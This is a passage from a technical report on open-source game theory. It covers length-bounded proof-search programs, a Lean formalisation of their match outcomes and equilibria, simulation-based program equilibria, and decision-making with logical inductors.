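- S can check its own proofs at a moderate cost. If φ has a proof of k symbols, S can prove □ₖφ in at most E(k) symbols, and S can also prove the general rule behind this. The function E must grow slowly enough that E applied to any multiple of log k eventually stays far below k.

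The statement p(k) has to mention k because DupocBot's code contains its own limit. Critch explains in the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that this was the main obstacle. The logician Pavel Pudlák had already studied statements about short proofs, and his results would probably have given a quick proof if the programs had not referred to the lengths of proofs about themselves.

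As in the unbounded case, the argument uses a self-referential sentence. Choose a limit g(k) that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays far below k. Let L(k) be a sentence equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. S can prove this fact in at most E(g(k)) symbols.
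2. Together, these two proofs give a proof of p(k). Its length is about g(k) + E(g(k)) plus a multiple of log k, which is less than k once k is large.
3. So □ₖp(k) is true, and by the theorem's premise, p(k) is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 establish L(k) for all large k at once, in a single proof of some fixed length.
5. To get a proof of L(k) for one particular k, it is enough to add a line that inserts this number, which takes about log k symbols. For large k, the total is less than g(k).
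6. L(k) therefore has a short proof, and p(k) follows by steps 1 to 3.

A large k helps because of step 5. The general proof stays the same length as k grows, and inserting k adds only about log k symbols, while the limit on proof length is k.

For DupocBot, let p(k) be the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the search finds it and the program cooperates. S can prove this implication from the code, so the theorem applies, and the two copies cooperate for every k above some threshold. By the same argument, two copies of CupodBot(k) defect against each other when k is large, even though CupodBot looks more generous than DupocBot.

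Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs with different limits, as long as each program raises its limit by an amount that grows with the length of its opponent's code. Another version covers programs that randomize their choices. Suppose a program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and otherwise defects. With q = 0.95 and a large limit, two copies of this program both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

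DupocBot cooperates only if it can verify within k symbols that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues point out that it therefore defects against an opponent whose code is too complex to analyse within that limit, even if that opponent would cooperate.

### How large k must be

The theorem establishes that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Levine posed this as an open problem in September 2026: given a k-symbol proof of □P → P, how many symbols can the shortest proof of P require, as a function of k and the length of P? A polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

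Levine also asks for an explicit threshold for two copies of DupocBot(k) in one specific proof system. Finding one requires first repairing Critch's argument, because step 2 above compares growth rates, and S itself must prove that one quantity eventually exceeds the other. The comparison could be true without S being able to prove it. As a first experiment, Levine suggests programming a bounded search in a weak proof system, giving it two specific programs, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. One could then see whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of the programs.

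The search can also take too long, because the number of strings grows exponentially with k and checking them in alphabetical order quickly becomes impractical. Critch and colleagues reply that their theorems don't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Programs written independently would need more flexible search methods, which would be somewhat slower. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots built on an existing proof assistant could cooperate on an ordinary retail computer, but leave this as an open problem.

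### DupocBot against CupodBot

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) replaced the list of assumptions with one fully specified proof system. The system is PA with two extra symbols, c_C and c_D, which stand for the two moves. An added axiom makes one of them 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. A proof's length is its number of symbols, each counted equally.

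Duclaux and colleagues proved the bounded theorem outright for this system. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the work of checking a proof is proportional to its length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough because the argument requires checking only proofs whose length is at most some power of log k. They did not compute the threshold for cooperation, and their bound is unlikely to give a practical one. Even ignoring constants, the sixteenth power of log₂ k stays below k only once k exceeds about 10³², though the true threshold could be far lower.

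For this system, the symmetry between c_C and c_D settles a match that Critch and colleagues left open. They conjectured that for large k, DupocBot(k) defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates. This would follow if the two programs, which are mirror images, had to make opposite moves, because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. But Critch and colleagues noted that exchanging C and D in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker, so one program's search might succeed where its mirror image's search fails.

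Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap with a method they call transposition:

1. Take any proof in the system and exchange c_C and c_D throughout. PA's axioms don't contain these symbols, and the added axiom is available in both orders, so the result is a valid proof of the same length.
2. A sentence therefore has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when its transposed sentence does.
3. If one exchanges C and D everywhere in two programs, including in the sentences they search for, their searches succeed or fail as before. Each program then makes the opposite of its original move.
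4. Transposing DupocBot gives CupodBot, and transposing CupodBot gives DupocBot. Transposing both players therefore gives the same match with the seats exchanged, so the two programs must make opposite moves.
5. DupocBot cannot cooperate while CupodBot defects, because DupocBot is unexploitable. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Step 3 needs care because a sentence about a program has to refer to it by a number, and an ordinary numeral doesn't change when c_C and c_D are swapped. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program with an expression that contains both symbols, chosen so that swapping them produces the name of the transposed program.

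With this report's payoffs, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1. The result holds at every k, whereas results that use Löb's theorem hold only for large k. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both sentences are true, but neither program finds a proof within k symbols. The theorem covers only proof systems with this exact symmetry, so it doesn't settle the match for every system that Critch and colleagues' assumptions allow.

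### A cautious program that always defects

Critch and colleagues also describe DIMCID(k), short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection", which should pre-empt exploitation. It searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. In an exercise marked "easy", they ask what happens when DIMCID meets CooperateBot, and answer that both cooperate. This seems right, since CooperateBot never defects.

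Duclaux and colleagues proved that the answer is wrong for large k. DIMCID defects against CooperateBot and against every other program:

1. Suppose "DIMCID defects" has a short proof.
2. Then "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" also has a short proof, because its premise is refutable.
3. DIMCID finds this proof and defects.
4. So if "DIMCID defects" has a short proof, it is true. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, DIMCID defects.

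The argument doesn't depend on the opponent's behaviour. DIMCID acts on a spurious proof, like the agent that took $5 in the five-and-ten problem. The result also solves another of Critch and colleagues' open problems, since DupocBot and DIMCID must both defect when they meet.

The related program CIMCIC(k), "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", avoids the problem. It cooperates when it finds a proof of "if CIMCIC cooperates, its opponent cooperates". Cooperating makes the premise true, so its opponent also cooperates, because the proof system is sound. Critch and colleagues had already shown that for large k, CIMCIC cooperates with its copy and with DupocBot.

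### The proofs in Lean

Mistakes like the one about DIMCID are easy to make by hand, which is one reason to have a computer check the proofs. Duclaux and colleagues formalised their system in Lean, in about 159,000 lines containing some 11,000 theorems and lemmas. They designed the definitions, theorem statements and overall structure, and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. The project took about two months. About 96,000 of the lines prove the degree-16 bound on the work needed to check proofs, which replaces an assumption in the earlier papers.

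The kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, accepts every theorem without any axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI agent wrote a given proof. But the kernel doesn't check whether a definition captures the intended idea. A reader has to judge that by inspecting ten definitions, including those of proof length and of what it means for a program to make a move. The project builds on *Foundation*, a Lean library of mathematical logic that already contained Gödel's two incompleteness theorems.

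An earlier workshop version, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covered nine programs, which make 45 pairings, counting each program's match against a copy of itself. People wrote the original proofs of these outcomes. The researchers then built an AI pipeline that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into Lean-checked theorems about its matches. The pipeline proved 40 of the 45 outcomes again without human help.

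Duclaux and colleagues name *ModalAgents* (2026), a Lean library by A. M. Berns, as the closest earlier work. It formalises the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, whose proof searches have no length limit, so it doesn't address how large k must be.

### Proving that a search failed

Even with these tools, some matches remain undecided because they depend on whether one program can prove, within k symbols, that another search with the same limit fails. For any fixed k, S can prove such a failure by checking every candidate string, but that proof is enormous. A shorter proof may exist, but it doesn't always fit within k symbols.

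A sound proof system S cannot always certify the result of a failed proof search within the same length limit as the search. The program AntiBot(k), for example, searches for a proof in S of at most k symbols that it defects against its copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would defect because S is sound, but it would also find the proof and cooperate, which is a contradiction. So no such proof exists, the search fails, and AntiBot defects. If S could always certify a failed search within the same limit, it would contain a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects, which is the proof just ruled out.

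This affects ordinary matches too. DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and then does the opposite of what the opponent did. DupocBot(k) defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. To cooperate in return, DupocBot has to find a proof of at most k symbols that DBot cooperates. That proof must show that DupocBot's search fails against DefectBot, meaning that no proof of at most k symbols shows that DefectBot cooperates. It is easy to prove in S that DefectBot does not cooperate, so a proof that it does would make S inconsistent. DupocBot therefore has to prove, within k symbols, roughly that S contains no contradiction of up to k symbols.

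Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". By Gödel's theorem, S cannot prove its full consistency, but it can prove Con(n) for each particular n, because this requires only a finite check. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that the proof must have at least nᵋ symbols for some ε above zero. Duclaux and colleagues ask whether about n symbols are enough. They call this the bounded consistency problem, and as far as they know, it is open. The exact length matters because a proof of 2n symbols would be too long for DupocBot to find.

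Duclaux and colleagues decided 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine all involve DupocBot or CIMCIC, and for each they proved what happens if the required proofs fit within the limit and what happens if they don't. If DupocBot finds its proof in one of these matches, then S has a proof of Con(n), for an n just below k, that is only slightly longer than k symbols. Proving that DupocBot finds its proof would therefore also solve the bounded consistency problem.

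The same difficulty affects PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded version exists, and Duclaux and colleagues constructed one. With length limits, switching to PA+1 for the DefectBot check no longer solves the problem, and the only remedy is a larger limit. In Duclaux and colleagues' matches, every program has the same limit. The bounded PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy if the required proofs fit within that limit, and defects against both if they don't.

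### Equilibria among eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues used the proved outcomes to find every equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit one of eight programs. Each program can read the other's full source code, and k is large and the same for all programs.

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always |
| DefectBot | never |
| TitForTatBot | if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
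| DBot | if its opponent defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | if its opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that imitates its opponent |
| DupocBot(k) | if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it |
| CupodBot(k) | if it finds no proof that its opponent defects against it |

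The players may choose their programs at random. With the payoffs used throughout this report, the equilibria fall into three groups:

| What each player submits | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 1 | 2 |
| CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) or EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot (up to 1/3) | 0 | 0 |

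In the first group, DupocBot protects the other programs from exploitation. Suppose a player submits CooperateBot with probability c and DupocBot otherwise. An opponent that submits DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from DupocBot, or 3c on average. Cooperating would get 2, so DefectBot does no better as long as c is at most 2/3. TitForTatBot needs similar protection because it cooperates with OBot, which defects against it. When a player mixes all three programs, the smallest possible share of DupocBot is 1/9. DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

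The equilibrium in which both players submit DupocBot holds against programs of any kind, not only these eight, as does the equilibrium between two FairBots. The mixed equilibria are less secure because a new program might do better against them.

To see which equilibrium a population might reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations with random initial shares of the eight programs. Programs with above-average payoffs became more common. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and in 955 of them CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside DupocBot.

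Two of the game's 36 pairings, DupocBot against DBot and against EBot, depend on the bounded consistency problem. The results above assume that the required proofs don't fit within the length limit, so DupocBot defects and gets 3 in both matches. If they do fit, both programs in each match cooperate. The three groups of equilibria remain and two more partly cooperative equilibria appear, but only 959 of 1,000 simulated populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 are still defecting when the simulation ends.

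The choice of programs also has some effect on how often populations reach full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues added two "troll" programs, each of which cooperates with everyone except one named target. One targets DupocBot and so cooperates even with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage. With the trolls added, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation under the original assumption about the undecided matches. When the researchers also added CIMCIC, which the trolls don't target, and its mirror image, every population again reached full cooperation.

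## Programs that run each other instead of proving things

A program that can read its opponent's code can also run it to see what it does. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, determined how much programs can achieve by reading each other's code in any way, for every game with finitely many players and actions. This result helps us judge how well running the opponent's code works.

His theorem uses a player's minimax payoff, which is the lowest average payoff that the other players can force on it when it responds to them as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 0, because the best response to a defector is to defect. A program equilibrium can give the players a particular set of average payoffs if and only if two conditions hold:

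- Feasibility: the players can get these payoffs by choosing their actions independently, each with some fixed probabilities.
- Individual rationality: every player gets at least its minimax payoff.

Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games. The proof extends CliqueBot. All players submit the same program, which contains a target strategy for each player and, for each player i, the strategies the others can use to hold i to its minimax payoff. The program compares its own text with every other program. If they all match, it plays its target strategy. If only player i's program differs, it plays its part in punishing i. A player who deviates alone therefore gets at most its minimax payoff, so it gains nothing by deviating.

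The theorem allows both mutual cooperation and very lopsided results. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used so far, the first player gets 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 and the second gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. The first player accepts this because the second player's program defects against any other program. The second player could cooperate as little as a third of the time, which would leave the first with 0. Oesterheld therefore has mixed feelings about folk theorems, which game theorists often regard as good news.

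Like CliqueBot, Tennenholtz's program works only if everyone submits exactly the same text. His programming language also has no loops, so every program halts. Fortnow (2008) proved a more general folk theorem for ordinary programs, using payoffs that shrink as a program takes longer to compute its move.

### Stopping at random

The obvious way for a program to avoid comparing texts is to run its opponent's program, see what move the opponent makes against it, and copy that move. Against DefectBot this takes one run. But when two such programs play each other, neither ever halts, because each run has to wait for another run inside it to return a move, and the nesting never ends.

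Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a small change. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, does the following:

1. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent.
2. Otherwise, it runs its opponent against itself and copies the move.

When two of these programs meet, each run stops immediately with probability ε. The probability that the chain goes beyond n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last run returns "cooperate", and each earlier run copies the result of the run it called, so both programs cooperate. The average length of the chain is 1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε runs. With ε = 0.01, that is 100 runs, made up of the original and 99 simulations.

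DefectBot gets 3 from this program with probability ε and 0 otherwise, or 3ε on average. It would get 2 by cooperating, so defecting is worse if ε is below 2/3.

The same limit holds for opponents that randomise. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability p, using its own random numbers. It cannot tell whether it is in a simulation, so it also cooperates with probability p there. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3, so the opponent's average payoff is

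3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p

If ε is below 2/3, this is highest at p = 1, where it equals 2. No program that halts can do better, so two ε-grounded FairBots form a program equilibrium.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The same method turns other strategies for repeated games into programs with the same properties, as long as the strategies respond only to the opponent's last move. Tit for tat loses a little to a constant defector in the first round. Similarly, the ε-grounded FairBot gets −ε on average against DefectBot, which is the worst it can do against any opponent that halts.

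### Three or more players

With three players, a program might want to run both of its opponents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show why this fails. Each run now starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2. The probability f that the whole process ends satisfies

f = ε + (1 − ε)f²

because either the first run stops immediately or both of the runs it starts must end. The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and for ε below 1/2 the smaller one is correct. With ε = 0.1, the programs halt only one time in nine.

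Running one opponent chosen at random is enough in some games, but not when a program has to know who defected first. Suppose player 1 can punish player 2 only by giving player 2's money to player 3, and can punish player 3 only by doing the reverse. If player 1 runs player 3's program and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 3 defected first or was punishing player 2 for defecting in a deeper simulation.

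Cooper and colleagues' solution is to make all the simulations stop together. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and does the following:

1. It counts the numbers before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, it chooses a move without running anything.
3. Otherwise, it runs every program, including itself, on the same list with the first number removed, then with the first two removed, and so on up to T.
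4. It chooses its move in response to all the results.

A program that receives a shortened list counts a smaller T, so no chain of calls can be deeper than the original T. In effect, the programs play an imaginary repeated game in which T rounds have already taken place. Their strategies can depend on the whole history, so even with two players they can do things that the ε-grounded FairBot can't, such as defecting forever after a single defection. The number of runs grows exponentially with T, and for small ε the average running time is infinite even though the programs halt with probability 1. But most of the runs are duplicates, so if the programs store and reuse results, the average time is finite and grows only polynomially with 1/ε.

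### Shared and private randomness

How much these programs can achieve depends on whether the real players receive the same list. Cooper and colleagues prove that if they do, a full folk theorem holds, meaning the programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minimax payoff. Some of these payoffs require the players to randomize together, for example by using a shared coin toss to decide which player exploits the other.

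The players could create a shared list by each putting a random string in their program and having the programs combine the strings. No player could bias the result through its choice of string. But a finite string allows only a limited number of rounds, and a program running in the last round can't be a simulation, so it can safely defect. The players must also agree on how to use the list. If their values of ε differ slightly, the programs still halt, but they no longer correspond to players in one repeated game.

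With private lists, each program simulates a different game from its opponents. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. If only one defects, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. Any pirate can instead hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout any one pirate's simulations. Each of the other two then detects a defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 actually does. Even if each hires lawyers whenever it detects a defection, both do so at once only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 gets 10.75 on average. If they retaliate by defecting instead, pirate 1 gets about 10.66. Both averages are higher than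 the 10 it gets from full cooperation, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs.

Other algorithms have the same problem. Cooper and colleagues prove that with private randomness, no programs that use each other's code only by running it can sustain full cooperation among the pirates, apart from programs that punish by never halting. Tennenholtz's folk theorem therefore fails for simulation without shared randomness.

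It does hold for payoffs strictly above the minimax in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. In these games, correlation between the players' random choices doesn't affect their expected payoffs. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here is such a game, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

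Sometimes it is better if only one program simulates the other. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double, $6. Player 2 can then return $4 or keep everything. Player 2 submits a program that always returns the $4. Player 1's program runs player 2's program twice with different random numbers and sends the money only if both runs return the $4.

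Running it once would not be enough. If player 2's program were greedy a quarter of the time, it would receive the money 75% of the time and keep an average of $3 from it, earning $2.25 on average instead of $2. With two runs, it would receive the money only 56% of the time and earn about $1.69. The algorithm that uses lists of random numbers cannot sustain this equilibrium when the lists are private. Exactly which equilibria simulation can reach in that case is an open question.

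### Simulation compared with proof

Duclaux and colleagues point out that a completed simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does. But if that program randomises, one run shows only one of its possible moves.

Simulation is far easier to program than proof search, but it can be slow. Halving ε halves what a constant defector gains, but doubles the average number of runs. Filan finds this wasteful, because the proof that two FairBots cooperate has a fixed length. Oesterheld largely agrees, but suggests that a compiler could recognise when two programs will only call each other until one cooperates, and skip the calls. DupocBot has to search for a proof instead, which also takes time. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* prefers simulation because proving how an arbitrary program behaves is beyond its author's skill, but it also complains about the run times.

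Both methods tolerate rewritten code better than CliqueBot does. The ε-grounded FairBot responds to what its opponent does, not to how the opponent's code is written. DupocBot can also cooperate with a rewritten program, but only if it finds a proof about the new version within its length limit. Cooper and colleagues' programs for several players are less flexible because they rely on everyone using the random numbers in the same way.

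DupocBot is unexploitable, but the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with an opponent that defects, and not only because of ε. If an opponent cooperates half the time, its simulated move and its real move are separate random draws, so for small ε the program cooperates while the opponent defects in about a quarter of games. The program is protected in the sense that its average payoff never falls below −ε.

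The main argument for simulation concerns unfamiliar programs. Cooper and colleagues point out that a large neural network is straightforward to run, but it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output. DupocBot defects when it can't find a proof. But DupocBot always halts, while a program that simulates an opponent stuck in an endless loop gets stuck too. Filan and Oesterheld see the proof-based results less as a practical design than as a model of agents with good beliefs about each other. On this view, the results matter only if something like Löb's theorem also holds for beliefs that fall short of proof.

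Like FairBot, the ε-grounded version doesn't exploit CooperateBot. PrudentBot does, but Oesterheld considers its check against DefectBot a somewhat crude test. Ideally, a program would find out whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program itself defected. Filan doubts that a program can find this out by simulation, because it is unclear which program to run as "this program, except that it defects".

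Oesterheld also argues that exploiting CooperateBot can be a mistake. A sophisticated player might choose its program at random from a series. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot, the third cooperates only with those who cooperate with the second, and so on. Anyone who defects against CooperateBot would then lose the second program's cooperation. He thinks this is a reason for caution against an expert, but that in a tournament, where many entries are naive, a program should usually try to exploit them.

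The players don't have to use the same method. Suppose an ε-grounded FairBot meets CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". If CIMCIC cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot does too, because it either cooperates immediately or copies CIMCIC's move. This is easy to prove from the code without Löb's theorem, so if the limit on proof length is large enough, CIMCIC finds the proof and both programs cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with proof-based FairBots and, after a minor modification, with PrudentBot.

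## Choosing with probabilities over unproved mathematics

DupocBot defects whenever it finds no short proof that its opponent will cooperate, even if the same opponent has cooperated in a thousand similar matches. As Levine points out, an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need to assign a probability to the program's move before any proof is available. The program's code already determines the move, so the agent is uncertain only because it lacks the time to work it out. Researchers call this logical uncertainty.

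Ordinary probability theory does not allow a reasoner to be uncertain about unproved mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the sentence φ, "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so a reasoner who obeys them must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. Applying this law only to implications already proved would avoid the problem, but it leaves open which probabilities to assign before the proof.

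### Sentences priced like shares

A logical inductor is a procedure that puts a price between $0 and $1 on every sentence of a formal language and revises the prices each day. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

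A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is a program that produces buy and sell orders for each day, in amounts that may depend on the prices up to and including that day. It is efficient if it produces its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. Its holdings are valued under every labelling of the sentences as true or false that fits the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all the labellings still possible on each day, is bounded below but not above.

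Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10 by then. Its net worth then grows by 50 cents a day without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and a trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining labelling. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why the definition counts this as a gain. A market that paid out only on proofs would only forecast which sentences are provable. Valuing shares by labellings lets unprovable sentences have probabilities above zero and makes the probabilities of φ and "not φ" sum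 to 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces a logical inductor for any deductive process. The main difficulty is that prices and trades depend on each other. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ is below 50 cents". A share of χ is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents, because χ is then true, and nothing otherwise. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. The definition therefore requires orders to vary continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

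The algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders, adding more of them each day to a single "supertrader" that combines their orders. It then finds prices at which, roughly speaking, the supertrader makes no trades. This ensures that no trader on the list can exploit the market.

Many useful properties follow, usually because a market without them would offer some trader an endless profit:

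- Prices converge. If the price of φ kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability and every theorem costs $1.
- Prices can run ahead of proofs. Take any sequence of theorems that a program can write down quickly, however long their proofs are. The price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1. If a program cooperates with every opponent on a list, for example, the inductor comes to expect this of the nth opponent by day n, even if running the match would take far longer.
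- Prices reflect frequencies where there is no better information. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents.

### The value of an action the agent does not take

A logical inductor doesn't make decisions. The obvious way to turn it into a decision-maker is to follow EDT. On day n, the agent takes the action a with the highest value of

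Eₙ[U | A = a]

which is the expected payoff U given that action, calculated from that day's prices.

A conditional value is a ratio, so it is unreliable when the action is very unlikely. Suppose an action would certainly bring a payoff of 1 rather than 0, and market prices imply a 0.1% chance that the agent takes it. The sentence "the agent takes this action and gets 1" should then cost 0.1 cents. If it costs 0.001 cents, the price is wrong by less than a tenth of a cent, but the conditional value is 0.01 instead of 1.

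*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) uses the five-and-ten problem to show that such an error can last forever. Taking $5 has a payoff of 0.5 and taking $10 has a payoff of 1. In the construction, one trader starts with most of the money in the market. Each day it holds the conditional value of taking $5 at 0.5 and that of taking $10 near 0 by trading conditional contracts, which become void if the agent does not take the action they concern.

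The agent compares these values and takes $5. The trader's contracts about $5 are accurate and its contracts about $10 become void, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Traders with a correct estimate for $10 can't profit from that estimate, because their contracts become void too. Like a spurious proof, the bad estimate survives because the agent acts on it.

This is a worst case, and Sam Eisenstat pointed out in the comments that an inductor handles it correctly if it respects propositional logic and gives probability 1 to everything already proved. But probabilities were meant for problems in which the agent has no proof of what an action leads to. Benson-Tilsen, a co-inventor of logical induction, described a scheme that trains the market on the actions the agent actually takes, and expected the scheme to make the same kind of error.

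### Forced exploration

One remedy is to make the agent take any action whose probability has fallen below some small number ε. This resembles the rule that makes Slepnev's agent do whatever it has proved it won't do, except that this agent sometimes has to act on its rule. In the five-and-ten problem, the rich trader's contracts about $10 then sometimes take effect and cost the trader money, so the agent eventually takes $10 in all but a fraction ε of cases. But an agent that makes many decisions will sometimes take a disastrous action on purpose.

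Garrabrant considers another drawback more serious. An agent can now take an action either because it has the highest value or because the exploration rule requires it, and other parties may be able to predict one but not the other. He changes the payoff to

U = (A + 100p) / 1000

where A is the amount the agent takes and p is the probability that its own inductor gives to its taking $5. This is essentially Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent. With ε = 0.01, and leaving out the division by 1000, the payoffs are:

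| | p = 0.99 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Take $5** | 104 | 6 |
| **Take $10** | 109 | 11 |

An agent that nearly always took $5 would get about 104. But p doesn't change when the agent explores, because the inductor cannot predict which rounds will be explorations. At any given p, taking $10 therefore earns 5 more than taking $5. The agent learns this, shifts towards $10, and ends up with about 11. This problem disappears if the predictor is powerful enough to predict the explorations, because taking $5 as an experiment then earns the large reward.

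The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose both cooperate at first. When the agent defects as an experiment, the opponent doesn't foresee it and still cooperates, so the agent gets 3 instead of 2. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect defection, and both end up with 0. The agent treats the opponent's prediction in each round as independent of its own move, even though its behaviour changes that prediction over many rounds.

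The underlying question is how a program should determine which quantities it controls. Critch poses this as an open problem in *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016). In his version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor searches all strings of at most k symbols for a proof that the agent takes one box. If k is large enough, an agent that regards the search result as under its control gets $1,000,000, while one that regards it as fixed gets $1,000. Critch expects the answer to involve degrees of control, since a program also has to decide how to treat things like a copy of its code with a comment added.

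Even against a predictor that foresees exploration, the agent can do badly because it has learned too much. Suppose the agent knows a random bit b that the predictor doesn't. If b = 1, the agent gets a bonus of up to $100, in proportion to the predictor's confidence that the agent would take $5 if b were 0. The best policy is to take $5 when b = 0 and $10 when b = 1, which earns $5 and $110 respectively, or $57.50 on average.

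Garrabrant's agent almost always takes $10, because there is no bonus at stake when b = 0, and when b = 1 it can no longer affect what it would have done otherwise. It therefore averages only about $10. An updateless agent would choose its policy using the beliefs it held before it learned b. But a logical inductor does not form its beliefs by updating a fixed prior, so it has no prior to go back to. Garrabrant finds the same structure in poker, and in people who know no secret but act as if they might know one. Acting this way can hurt them socially, but it would help them keep a secret if they had one, because they act the same way in either case.

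### Hypotheses that promise rewards

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces an endless sequence of decision problems. In each one, the agent chooses from a finite set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory defines only this reward and assigns no values to the options the agent does not choose.

The starting point is a problem that no agent with perfect logical knowledge can solve consistently. Option a₀ always yields ½. Option a₁ yields 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of each option would know its own choice and then prefer the other one.

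Instead of asking for the right choice in a single problem, Oesterheld and colleagues define what it means to learn well. A hypothesis is a program that, for each problem, recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also makes a choice and gives an estimate of its reward. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, for a given class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

- No overestimation: in the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
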